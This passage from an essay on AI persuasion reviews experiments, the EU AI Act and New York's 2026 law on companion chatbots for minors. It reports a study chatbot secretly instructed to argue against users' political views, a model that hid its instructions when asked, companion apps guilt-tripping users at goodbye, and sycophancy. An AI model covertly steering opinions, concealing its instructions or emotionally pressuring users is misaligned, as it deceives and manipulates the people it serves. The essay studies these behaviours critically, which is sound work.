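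AI's advantage seems to come from speed. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' pace and length, it made 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37 and lost its lead over the coached debaters.

The AI also raised more money than canvassers in a separate trial, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6p compared with a conversation about something else, and the AI increased it by 21.3p.

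Five to ten months later, the opinions of people who had talked with the AI were still 1.9 points closer to its position, down from 12.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. Even these trials were not completely open, because nobody told participants whether they were talking to a person or a program. But participants had agreed to take part in a study, and their partner argued openly for its side.

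*AI chatbots can persuade voters* estimates that political advertising changes vote choices by less than one percentage point. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared models directly with campaign advertisements, using 19,145 participants, and found the models more persuasive. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports an American election trial in which a six-minute conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly four points out of 100.

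### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these trials, the researchers made sure that the persuasive conversation took place. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what would happen if a company slipped its views into people's ordinary use of a chatbot. They built a general-purpose chatbot, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota spent four weeks getting used to it. Then, for eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version with a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everybody. The chatbot could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally.

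The rest used an ordinary version. At the end, 632 of those people each had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert version moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point. The margin of error runs from −1.6 to 3.7, so the true figure could be zero. A more sensitive scale that combined three questions showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved opinion by 21 points.

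The covert chatbot had few opportunities to bring up basic income, mentioning it in about 3.4% of conversations. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site, 40% of its users never encountered the subject. As a group, users of the covert version were still slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much effect, and that doing so would be easier to regulate and more likely to annoy customers.

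That also explains how the Zurich accounts could do so well in secret. On r/changemyview, every post is an opening.

### Is hidden influence the greater danger?

The two chatbots differed in more than secrecy, so their effects of 1 point for the covert one and 21 for the open one are not enough to show whether hidden manipulation is more dangerous, as one might expect if manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. The sentences that named basic income totalled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical open one. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some users of the covert version had last seen an argument weeks before their views were measured. They cancelled a later survey that would have shown how much of the 21 points lasted.

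The same conversation is more persuasive when its purpose is hidden. In the British experiment on disclosure described earlier, showing people the chatbot's instructions halved its persuasive effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some of 2,144 Americans that ChatGPT was biased against their party, which cut its persuasiveness by 28%. The researchers were using ChatGPT to correct a mistaken belief about economic policy, so the warning made people less receptive to an accurate correction.

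Secrecy therefore makes an argument more effective but usually leaves less room to make it. This limit disappears when the user brings up the subject. In a pilot study, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was secretly instructed to present social media favourably. The effect was about five times as large as in the eight weeks on basic income, and more than half of it remained three weeks later.

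Ruth's chatbot didn't need to bring up the fund, because she had asked about it. In the bookshop experiment, the chatbot that tried to hide its salesmanship steered far more people to sponsored books than a search page did, though fewer than the chatbot that didn't hide it. For now, hidden influence is probably a greater danger in shopping than in politics. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures showing that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting in the last week of September 2026.

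A weak channel can still matter if it reaches everybody. Suppose a million voters use the same chatbot before a referendum. A covert instruction that moves opinion by one point would move 10,000 votes. Open conversations that move opinion by 21 points would have to reach about 48,000 people to move as many. A company can put a covert instruction into every conversation, but it can't make people stay for a debate. The instruction would also have to work outside the experiment, in which Velez and colleagues paid people to hold ten conversations a week.

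Even if the covert instruction had no effect, and so caused no outcome harm, it would still be objectionable. A person who asks for help with a household budget expects the answer to serve that purpose, and can't allow for a political aim they don't know about. The company also couldn't take credit for the lack of effect, since it hoped the instruction would work.

The covert chatbot argued for basic income with people who opposed it and against it with people who supported it, so it wasn't sharing a conviction with anybody. This differs from the way people often slip opinions into advice. An accountant who remarks over a tax return that a basic income would be simpler has hardly wronged the client, because the accountant presumably believes it and the client can ask about it. If a company's product did what the chatbot did, to users who hadn't consented to a study, that would be wrong even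 if it never persuaded anyone, though less wrong than if it did.

### Too many claims to check

Even when persuasion is open, people may not have time to assess the reasons they hear. In the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a roughly 14-minute conversation. Checking them at two minutes each would take more than an hour.

People don't seem to notice which claims are false. In the same trials, people were about equally likely to feel that their partner had lied or made things up, whatever share of the partner's claims was inaccurate. They felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

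There is a good case for allowing this channel anyway. Every claim stays on the screen, where the reader can copy it, ask for a source or come back to it the next day. Human persuaders also did better when they made more claims, and people don't consider a well-informed debater a manipulator. Limiting facts would also conflict with the goal of informing voters. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants' ratings of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100.

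Whether it counts as rational persuasion depends on why the number of claims matters, which Hackenburg and colleagues could not determine. Perhaps each claim adds a little weight, or one fact in thirty happens to matter to the listener. Either way, people are responding to reasons, some of which are false. But people may also take the number of facts as a sign that the case is strong, and then what the facts say would matter less.

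Researchers could pad a short argument with true but irrelevant facts and test whether it became more persuasive. If it did, some of the persuasive effect that seems to come from the argument's reasons would come from the number of facts. A designer who accepted that result could have the chatbot begin with the three claims its case most depends on, few enough for people to check, and give a source for each.

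Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes a different test, which compares the opinion changes that chatbots produce with those in deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a representative group of citizens discusses a question in a process designed for balance, and pollsters record how opinions change. Researchers used four such polls, with 2,460 people in all, as a benchmark for chatbots on the same topics. The test assumes that opinions in the polls change mainly for good reasons, such as new information and reflection. A chatbot would also pass if it used false claims to bring people to the opinion they would have reached in a poll.

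### Voters outside the conversation

Suppose a state holds a referendum on a basic income, and one voter, Dolores, never uses a chatbot. She will still live with the result and help pay for it, so she has an interest in how her neighbours are persuaded. She has no claim to stop them from hearing arguments, since voters in a democracy persuade one another.

Dolores can object if false claims decide the vote, or if one company decides which side gets an AI to argue for it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that even if every campaign could use the best models, the companies that make them would gain power by choosing which positions the models will argue for. They add that cheap persuasion might instead help small charities and local activists compete with richer rivals, so her own side might gain.

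She also can't answer an argument she never hears. Any member of r/changemyview could read the AI's replies and post a rebuttal underneath, but in a private conversation nobody from the other side is present. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors could send chatbots the same questions over time and watch for political answers. That should catch an instruction to push everyone in one direction. But their own chatbot chose its side according to each person's views, so an auditor would have to pose as several different voters to notice the pattern.

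Dolores shouldn't rely on the models to refuse, whatever rules their makers have on political manipulation. Velez and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. In simulated conversations, Claude argued its assigned side in 53 of 60 openings and DeepSeek in 45. DeepSeek also did not disclose its instructions when asked.

There is little sign so far that AI persuasion has changed an election. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for evidence of it outside experiments and found none. But during the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns experimented with AI that exchanges text messages with voters, mostly to hear from more of them but sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026).

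Voters may not welcome political outreach that uses AI. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the US and Britain to judge political outreach. They report that people judged it more harshly when it tried to persuade, and also when it used AI. A campaign will hear from the people its texts annoy, but Dolores doesn't receive the texts, so she can't complain about a false one, even if it loses her the vote.

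## Two legislatures draw the line: the EU and New York

Dolores can't complain about a text message she never sees, but she can vote for politicians who promise to ban such messages. Laws can protect people who have no say in a company's rulebook, including relatives, neighbours and children. The European Union and New York have both legislated against manipulative AI. The EU's AI Act contains a general test that depends on harm, while New York's new law lists twelve things that a chatbot may not do with a child, whether or not harm follows.

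### The European test

Article 5 of the AI Act, which the EU passed in 2024, prohibits a handful of uses of AI outright. Two of its provisions concern influence. To show that a company has broken one of them, a regulator has to establish every element in its column:

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" | Exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
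| Distortion of behaviour | Material distortion is the system's objective or its effect | The same |
| Impaired decision | The person becomes appreciably less able to make an informed decision, and makes one they would not otherwise have made | No such requirement |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, someone else or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or someone else |

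The words "or its effect" matter in a case like Ruth's, where the company never planned the remark about her father. The Act's preamble adds that the harm need not be intentional.

Leaving out the fund's worst year looks like a deceptive technique, and it made Ruth less able to decide well. If the fund lost a third of its value again, she would lose about £13,000 shortly before retiring, which is surely significant. But the company could answer that the fund has usually beaten inflation over six years, so harm was not reasonably likely. It could also argue that she would have moved her money even if she had known about the bad year. A regulator would need good evidence on both points, and the company holds most of it.

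Ruth's husband is in a better position under the Act than under OpenAI's chain of command, where he has no rank. His losses count as harm to "another person" under the Act, and anyone with grounds to think a company has broken it can complain to a national authority.

The test combines several of the philosophers' accounts of manipulation, including hidden influence and exploited weakness. Unlike any of those accounts, it also requires what Akbulut and colleagues call outcome harm, so process harm alone is not enough. A dishonest trick that wastes ten minutes of someone's time or costs them a few euros would not normally break either provision. Other EU laws cover some of these cases. For example, a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans false claims that an offer is available only for a very limited time.

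### How the Commission separates persuasion from manipulation

The European Commission, the EU's executive, published guidelines on the prohibitions in February 2025. They treat persuasion as lawful when it is transparent and respects people's autonomy. A persuasive system may appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should give accurate information, be open about its aims and leave people able to weigh what they hear. Manipulation mostly works through covert techniques and tends to benefit the manipulator at the other person's expense.

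One of the Commission's examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. Its users may suffer some discomfort and stress from quitting, but the Commission doesn't consider this significant harm, so the prohibition does not apply. This is surprising if you think manipulation is wrong because it is hidden. Unlike the smoker who asked a chatbot to shame her, someone under subliminal influence can't tell it to stop.

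The guidelines also cover manipulation that nobody designed. A system can fall under the prohibition even if it learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earned good ratings from people. Chatbots like those that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings could therefore be illegal if they caused enough harm.

The vulnerabilities covered by Article 5(1)(b) include being a child and living in extreme poverty. The Commission excludes loneliness and grief from "a specific social or economic situation" because anybody can experience them. To act against a companion app that exploits a lonely man of 45, a regulator would have to use Article 5(1)(a) instead, and would also have to show that the app impaired his decision.

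Regulators judge whether harm is significant by looking at how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how vulnerable the person was. Small harms can add up over time, which is important for chatbots because a single conversation rarely does serious harm.

Both prohibitions have applied since February 2025. Since that August, violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone duties for high-risk systems such as those that screen job applicants, but it did not propose changing the wording of either prohibition. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what "purposefully" or "significant" means. Until it does, companies have to judge first whether their own products comply, and regulators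 check afterwards.

### New York's twelve features

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the state's law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. She was running for re-election and had made reining in big technology companies central to her campaign (Gioino, 2026, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*).

The final text of the bill, S9051B, is New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026). Despite the title, it covers any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation in ordinary language, so it applies to ChatGPT as well as to apps that sell friendship. A company may not provide a chatbot to anyone under 18 if, at any point in a conversation, the chatbot does any of the following:

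- (a) suggests that it is a person or character who is human, alive or has human emotions
- (b) states or implies that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or is an authority figure
- (c) presents something as its personal opinion, or makes an emotional appeal
- (d) engages in flattery or sycophancy
- (e) asks unprompted questions about the user's emotions, or comments on them beyond a direct response
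- (f) uses information about the user's health, well-being or personal matters that it got more than twelve hours ago or in any earlier session
- (g) deceives minors about being a machine without feelings
- (h) has any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, if the attorney general has identified it in regulations
- (i) promotes or facilitates suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or illegal or abusive use of drugs or alcohol
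- (j) encourages the user to keep conversations secret, withdraw from other people or avoid seeking help
- (k) puts keeping the user engaged above its own safety guardrails
- (l) produces, describes or facilitates sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material

The same prohibitions apply when a company hasn't checked a user's age, so an adult who skips the check gets either the child's version or no chatbot.

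Most of these categories require no evidence of harm, and the first six concern ordinary features of conversation. That makes them much easier to enforce than the European test. A parent could prove a breach with one screenshot, while a European regulator might need months of records and an expert on the child's state of mind.

The two laws also differ in whose reactions count. To decide whether a technique distorts behaviour, the Commission borrows from consumer law, where the test is often how a reasonably well-informed and observant person would react. New York's definition of deception explicitly protects "credulous and unthinking minors". Under that definition, a cartoon owl that tells a child it missed them over the weekend might count as deceptive even if it would fool very few 16-year-olds.

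Chatbots for customer service, information about a company's products, research, technical help or improving efficiency are exempt if they cannot discuss anything else. Systems that businesses use internally are exempt even if they can discuss other things.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. She can also ask a court to make a company destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data. Members of the public can submit complaints through a website, so a worried grandparent can complain about a chatbot even if the child using it is happy with it.

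### From the pronoun "I" to a ban on flattery

The January draft of the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) barred a chatbot from calling itself "I" or "me" and prohibited flattery only where the chatbot put it above the user's safety. A second draft, printed later that year under the same title, dropped the pronoun rule and barred flattery outright.

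| | January draft | Second draft | Signed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling itself "I" | Illegal | Legal | Legal |
| Flattery | Illegal if put above safety | Illegal | Illegal |
| Promoting serious physical harm to others | Illegal | Illegal | Not on the list |
| Lawsuits by people who were injured | Yes | No | No |
| Exemption for narrow research and technical tools | No | No | Yes |

The pronoun rule was a poor guide to manipulation. "I found three bus routes" is harmless, and a chatbot could make a child feel guilty without using the word "I". The change to the rule on flattery is harder to assess. Under the January wording, a lawyer would have had to show that a compliment came at the expense of a child's safety, so the rule wouldn't have covered most flattery. The signed text doesn't require this, but it also doesn't define flattery. Telling a 13-year-old that her average essay is brilliant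 would presumably count, but truthfully telling her that her second paragraph is clearer than her first shouldn't.

It is odd for a law about protecting people to drop encouragement to harm others from its list while keeping encouragement to self-harm. If a chatbot encouraged a boy to attack a classmate, that would still break other laws in many cases, but this law would not cover it unless the conversation involved another barred feature.

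### Who wrote the list, and who was asked

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Alex Bores sponsored the bill. According to the New York State Senate's *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Introduces Bill to Protect Minors from AI Chatbots*, Gonzalez developed it with Attorney General Letitia James's office and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children and technology. Common Sense Media describes "near-daily engagement" with lawmakers and their staff, including two days of lobbying in Albany, the state capital.

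Supporters such as the Tech Oversight Project (2026), a campaign group, praised legislators who "refused to let Big Tech write the rules". Keeping companies out of the drafting is a reasonable response to one problem with company rulebooks, which is that companies profit from the conversations they regulate. But the attorney general now has a great deal of power over these conversations. Her office helped write the list, can add to it by regulation, and decides whom to sue. Voters can remove her and a judge can reject her reading of the law, while nobody outside OpenAI has comparable power over the Model Spec.

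The Business Council, New York's main business lobby, opposed the bill. In its memo *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, which Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026) dates to 9 May, the Council argued that the bill would effectively ban minors from using essential tools. It objected to the pronoun rule, the twelve-hour limit, the attorney general's power to add features, and private lawsuits with punitive damages. It also asked for an education exemption, arguing that poorer students may use a chatbot in place of a private tutor.

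The legislature dropped the pronoun rule and the private lawsuits. It kept the attorney general's power and the limit on memory, and it never added an explicit exemption for education. A tutoring program might qualify as "research or technical assistance" if it could discuss only schoolwork. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously on 5 June, a few days after the Senate.

Young people had some part in this. Common Sense Media brought teenagers to one of its lobbying days in March, and the Young People's Alliance, a youth advocacy group, supported the bill. But the New York State Senate's *NY Lawmakers and Common Sense Media Demand Passage of Online Protections* (2026), the press release about that day, quotes lawmakers, parents and a psychologist but no teenagers. The teenagers who took part had also come to support the bill, and one who wanted to keep her companion app would have had little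 reason to attend.

Surveys give a wider view, but they mostly measure use. Yanes (2026), in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human*, cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion and 52% used one at least a few times a month. In a June study by the research organization RAND, 19.2% of people aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for advice or help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed. According to Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors*, a fact sheet supporting the bill, one teenager in three found talking with AI companions as satisfying as talking with real-life friends, and about as many had felt uncomfortable with something a chatbot did.

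These figures don't show what teenagers think the rules should be. A girl who asks a chatbot for help when she is sad might be avoiding her parents, or she might be getting the only help available at midnight. Legislators don't have to let children decide, just as they don't with alcohol, but they could have asked young users which features they valued and which they had tried to escape. Young users might, for example, have answered differently about memory and guilt, which the law treats the same way.

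### A goodbye at eleven o'clock

The strongest evidence about one of the barred features comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, which examined 1,200 farewells across six popular companion apps. In roughly four cases in ten, the app replied with emotional pressure, such as guilt, a hint that the user was about to miss something, or a suggestion that it was too early to go. One of the six, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this, so a friendly chatbot can be built without such pressure.

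The researchers tested these replies in experiments with about 3,300 American adults. After an emotional reply to their goodbye, people sent up to 14 times as many messages as after a neutral one. That multiple is large partly because most people sent almost nothing after a neutral reply. As described earlier, enjoyment did not seem to explain why people stayed.

Suppose Leila, who is 15, tells her companion app at eleven on a school night that she is going to bed. It replies that it will be lonely until morning, and that it has just worked out something about the best friend she mentioned last week. Leila stays for another 40 minutes.

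This is an easy case under New York's law. The app has claimed a human emotion, made an emotional appeal and used something personal from an earlier session, which breaks (a), (c) and (f). It has probably also implied a personal relationship, which breaks (b). The law doesn't require proof that Leila lost sleep or that she would otherwise have logged off.

Under the AI Act, a regulator would start with Article 5(1)(b), because Leila's age is one of the listed vulnerabilities. The message seems to exploit it, and the experiments suggest that such messages do change behaviour, although the participants were adults. Significant harm would be harder to establish. One late night would not qualify, but it might if the app did this every evening for a term and Leila fell behind at school and stopped seeing her friends. The Commission's guidelines recognize that companion apps can cause serious harm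 by fostering emotional dependence. But the regulator would still have to connect the harm to the messages, and a teenager who is already unhappy may use the app more because she is unhappy.

A small change to the message alters the result in New York. Suppose the app replies, "Before you go, there's one more thing about the text your friend sent you tonight." The app has claimed no feelings or relationship, and it is using something Leila told it an hour ago. A lawyer could argue that this is an emotional appeal, but a court might well see it as an offer of information. Subtler appeals like this one provoke less backlash, so companies have good reason to switch to them.

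| Reply to a goodbye | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be lonely, to a child | Illegal | Illegal if significant harm is likely |
| Hints at something unsaid, to a child | Probably legal | Illegal if significant harm is likely |
| Claims to be lonely, to an adult who has passed an age check | Legal | Illegal if it impairs a decision and significant harm is likely |
| Claims to be lonely, to an adult who hasn't | Illegal | Illegal if it impairs a decision and significant harm is likely |

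The EU's test depends little on how a company words the message, so rewording it is a poor way to avoid the test. New York could respond to the quieter message by adding features to its list. But the attorney general may add only features that simulate companionship or deceive minors. A true and relevant remark about a friend's text might do neither, in which case the legislature would have to amend the law.

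### Too much and too little

Several of New York's categories prohibit things that most parents would welcome. If a boy tells a chatbot on Monday that he is allergic to nuts, it is not allowed to use that information when he asks for a biscuit recipe on Tuesday. Nor can it answer a question about painkillers more carefully because he said the day before that he had thought about hurting himself. Neither use is manipulative, and forbidding them could be dangerous. An exception for using old information to protect the child would have solved this with little downside.

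The limit on memory doesn't fully protect privacy either, because the law's text restricts what a chatbot uses, not what a company stores. A company could keep a conversation for years, provided that no chatbot feature used it. At the signing, however, Hochul said chatbots could no longer keep sensitive information about a minor's health, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

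Category (a) would seem to rule out a history lesson in which a chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln, because Lincoln was human. The ban on personal opinions would stop a tutoring program from telling a child, "I think you did a great job on that answer", an example given by The Business Council. The program could still tell her that the answer is correct and explain what makes it good, which limits the harm and gives her a reason she can check. In this respect, the rule pushes chatbots towards rational persuasion.

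The ban on flattery fits Cheng and colleagues' experiments fairly well, since the harm there came from agreement, not warmth. But no company knows how to prevent sycophancy completely. At the 9% rate that Anthropic reported for Claude, 1,000 conversations in which minors asked for guidance could cost a company up to $2.25 million if each sycophantic one counted as a violation. A prosecutor would probably not count every one, but companies have to rely on her restraint.

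The law also permits a lot of influence. A chatbot may give a 17-year-old a one-sided account of a political question, or quote an investment's average return without its worst year, as long as it doesn't present either as its own opinion. A sports shop's chatbot that can discuss only the shop's products might flatter a 14-year-old into buying expensive trainers, because customer service is exempt. False urgency isn't on the list. The legislature was thinking mainly about companionship, suicide and sex, and the people who campaigned for the law had good reason to focus on those. Bores, for example, cited Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide.

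Justine Gluck, an analyst at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, said in ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The main advantage of a list should be that a company can tell in advance what is illegal, and this unclear wording weakens it. The European test is vague too, but a company that misjudges "significant" there has at least put someone at risk. In New York, a company that misjudges "flattery" may owe a penalty for something that hurt nobody.

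For children's companion apps, a list of barred behaviours still seems the better choice. These behaviours are common, a screenshot can prove them, and few children lose anything important if an app can't pretend to be lonely. Adults use chatbots for everything from tax to grief, and a list this strict would rule out too much that they want, so a test based on harm is more reasonable for them. The EU could keep its general test and adopt a few of New York's prohibitions for children, such as the one on falsely claiming to have feelings.

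### Other American states

Twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York was already among them because of an earlier law, which has applied since November 2025 and has no extra duties for children. The new law adds to the earlier one, though The Business Council had wanted the state to see how the first law worked before passing a second.

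Most of the other states require "reasonable measures" to protect minors from things such as sexual content and emotional manipulation, a standard somewhere between the EU's and New York's. Connecticut's unusually strict standard bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions, even if those interactions never happen. Washington requires companies to stop their chatbots from expressly telling anyone, including adults, that they are human.

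California took a different approach in September 2026. Its new law bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and also requires companies to assess the risks to children, show how they reduced those risks and submit to an independent audit. An auditor with access to a company's records could check which replies keep children online after they say goodbye, and so find the subtle hints that New York's list does not cover. Gluck expects that other states may copy California or New York when their legislatures meet next year.

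States can also use older laws. In October, eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, which broadly ban deceptive business practices. Arizona's suit alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends, conduct that New York's category (j) explicitly covers.

### What age checks cost adults

To protect children, New York's law lets a company offer flattery, opinions and long-term memory only to users it has confirmed are adults, and a user's word is not enough. The company therefore has to check everybody, so if nine in ten of a chatbot's users are adults, it has to check nine adults for every child it identifies.

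The Business Council calls this contradictory, because the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the company actually knows to be under 18. Such a definition normally protects a company that doesn't know a user is a minor. Under this law, the company must also have used an approved method to check the user's age.

To protect privacy, the law requires companies to offer more than one way to determine a user's age, and at least one must work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the company. Companies may use the information only to determine age and must then delete it immediately, unless another law requires them to keep it. These rules reduce the risk of a leak but don't remove it, because somebody still has to collect the information first.

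People with the most to lose from identifying themselves may also have the most private conversations. A woman planning to leave a violent husband might reasonably refuse to show her face or passport to a chatbot company. She could still use a version without the barred features, which would serve her well for most questions. It would not flatter her or claim to love her. But it also couldn't remember from one day to the next that her husband reads her email, so she would have to keep explaining this.

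Adults who pass the check lose all of the law's protection. Martin, who can't sleep, would be protected from a chatbot that uses last week's confidences to sell him a blanket, but only until he proved he was over 18. It would make more sense to let adults choose. A company could check Martin's age and then ask him separately whether the chatbot may use his old disclosures, express opinions and use emotional language. The law allows this but doesn't require it.

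### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts the government's power to limit speech, and it protects children as well as adults. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors. The Court held that a state could not create a new category of forbidden speech just because legislators thought it was bad for children. An opponent of New York's law could argue that flattery and opinions are speech just as violent games are, and that teenagers have a right to hear them.

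New York could reply that it is regulating how a product behaves. Teenagers may still read any opinion they like, and a chatbot can still tell them what critics think of a film without pretending to have seen it. A chatbot's claim to be alive is also false, and the government has more room to restrict false statements that sell a product. This reply works well for (a) and (g), which concern deception. It is weaker for (c), because the law would forbid a chatbot to present assessments as its own even if the company had trained it to give honest ones and label them clearly as a machine's.

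Courts also have not decided whether a chatbot's output is protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI over a boy's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was. The company and Google later settled several lawsuits of this kind, which left the question open.

Another objection is that age checks burden adults' access to lawful speech. In 2025, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to verify visitors' ages. New York can cite that decision, but the Court relied on states' power to keep such material from minors. Nobody has established that states have a similar power to keep an AI's compliments from minors.

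New York's chatbot law relies on the methods for checking age under an earlier state law on addictive social media feeds. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has sued New York over that earlier law, as Dickerson (2026) reports in *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*. If those methods are not in effect, chatbot companies must use another reasonable method, so they would still have to check ages even if NetChoice won. A clause at the end of the chatbot law would also keep its other prohibitions in force if a court struck one down, such as the ban on opinions.

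## Who should have the last word

A judge could strike down New York's ban on flattery, the legislature could then pass a narrower one, and OpenAI could rewrite its Model Spec. All three have the power to decide how a chatbot may influence people. But anyone who disagrees with a decision could still ask why it should bind them. AI companies answer that they know their systems best and can act fastest. Others have argued that whether something is manipulation is a fact that nobody's decision can change, that the influenced person should decide, that rules must be justifiable to everyone they affect, or that the public should vote.

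### A fact that deciders can get wrong

Most definitions of manipulation don't mention anyone who decides whether it occurred. If Noggle is right that manipulators try to get people to make mistakes, then whether Ruth's chatbot manipulated her depends on whether it was pushing her into a mistake, not on what the company, Ruth or a legislature thinks. Similarly, a jury's verdict can send a man to prison, but it doesn't determine whether he committed the crime.

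This view fits the way people talk about manipulation they discover late. Someone who realises that an ex-partner manipulated her for years doesn't think it became manipulation when she noticed. The view also allows a whole society to be wrong. In the 1950s, doctors commonly hid cancer diagnoses from their patients and few people objected, but it still makes sense to ask whether the patients were wronged.

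Somebody has to say what the facts are before anyone can write a rule, but five accounts of manipulation led to five different verdicts on Ruth's conversation. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss "epistocratic" approaches, which leave moral questions about AI to experts on morality. They argue that the experts' answer is not fully justified, because we are uncertain about what is right and about the nature of moral questions. The philosopher David Estlund makes a related objection, that knowing better than everyone else does not by itself entitle a person to give them orders. He calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy.

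People who think it is a matter of fact whether something is manipulation can accept both points. On their view, approval from a company, a user or a parliament is only evidence that a channel is legitimate, so there should be a way to appeal any of their decisions. This usefully constrains whoever decides, but it doesn't help to choose who that should be.

### "As judged by themselves"

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended gentle influences, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, if they make people better off "as judged by themselves". The same standard would let Ruth decide whether her chatbot's influence was acceptable, because she knows what she wanted from the conversation and has to live with the result.

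But people often have mixed feelings about what they want. A smoker wants a cigarette and also wishes she didn't. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call such a wish a meta-preference, a preference about one's own preferences. In their example, one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them.

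They use this idea to criticise the recommender that gets no credit for changing people's tastes. If a man asks for help learning to enjoy opera, that recommender has no incentive to help him. A causal graph can't separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, because both follow the same path. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, therefore distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They also emphasise that people have preferences about how they change. The man might be happy to acquire a taste for opera from recordings, but not from an app that plays on his fear of seeming uneducated.

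Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask permission first, much as film ratings warn people before they watch. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. Someone who watched three 1970s musicals with a visiting aunt could then say that they don't like musicals.

Ashton and Franklin admit that a system could change people's meta-preferences before asking their permission. Suppose a chatbot spends a month telling Ruth that cautious people waste their lives, then asks whether she would like help becoming bolder, and she says yes. We could check that answer by asking whether she approves of having become someone who would say yes, but the month of conversations may have shaped that reply too, so it would also need checking, and so on. Gary Watson made a similar objection in 1975 to Harry Frankfurt's account of free will,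 which relies on desires about desires. Watson argued that a desire about a desire is just one more desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority.

The regress may matter less in practice than in theory. A new fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, and Ashton and Franklin think meta-preferences are generally more stable than preferences. A recommender might therefore change people's tastes without ever changing their deeper wishes. But a serious illness can change those wishes too, and nobody knows how easily a chatbot could do so over several months.

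Another reply comes from the philosopher John Christman, who holds, roughly, that a desire is someone's own if they wouldn't reject it after learning how they came to have it. A company could test this by telling customers that its chatbot mentions their family worries because this raises transfers, and asking whether they still approve. Some sales techniques would pass, since most of the book buyers who learned that their book was sponsored kept it. Months of influence could weaken a person's ability to judge how they came to want something, but an influence that people reject as soon as someone explains it to them has clearly failed the test.

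### When the earlier self and the later self disagree

A person may give different answers at different times even if nobody tampers with their judgement. In an example from Carroll and colleagues' work on changing preferences, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that and order a burger, and the assistant can't respect both requests.

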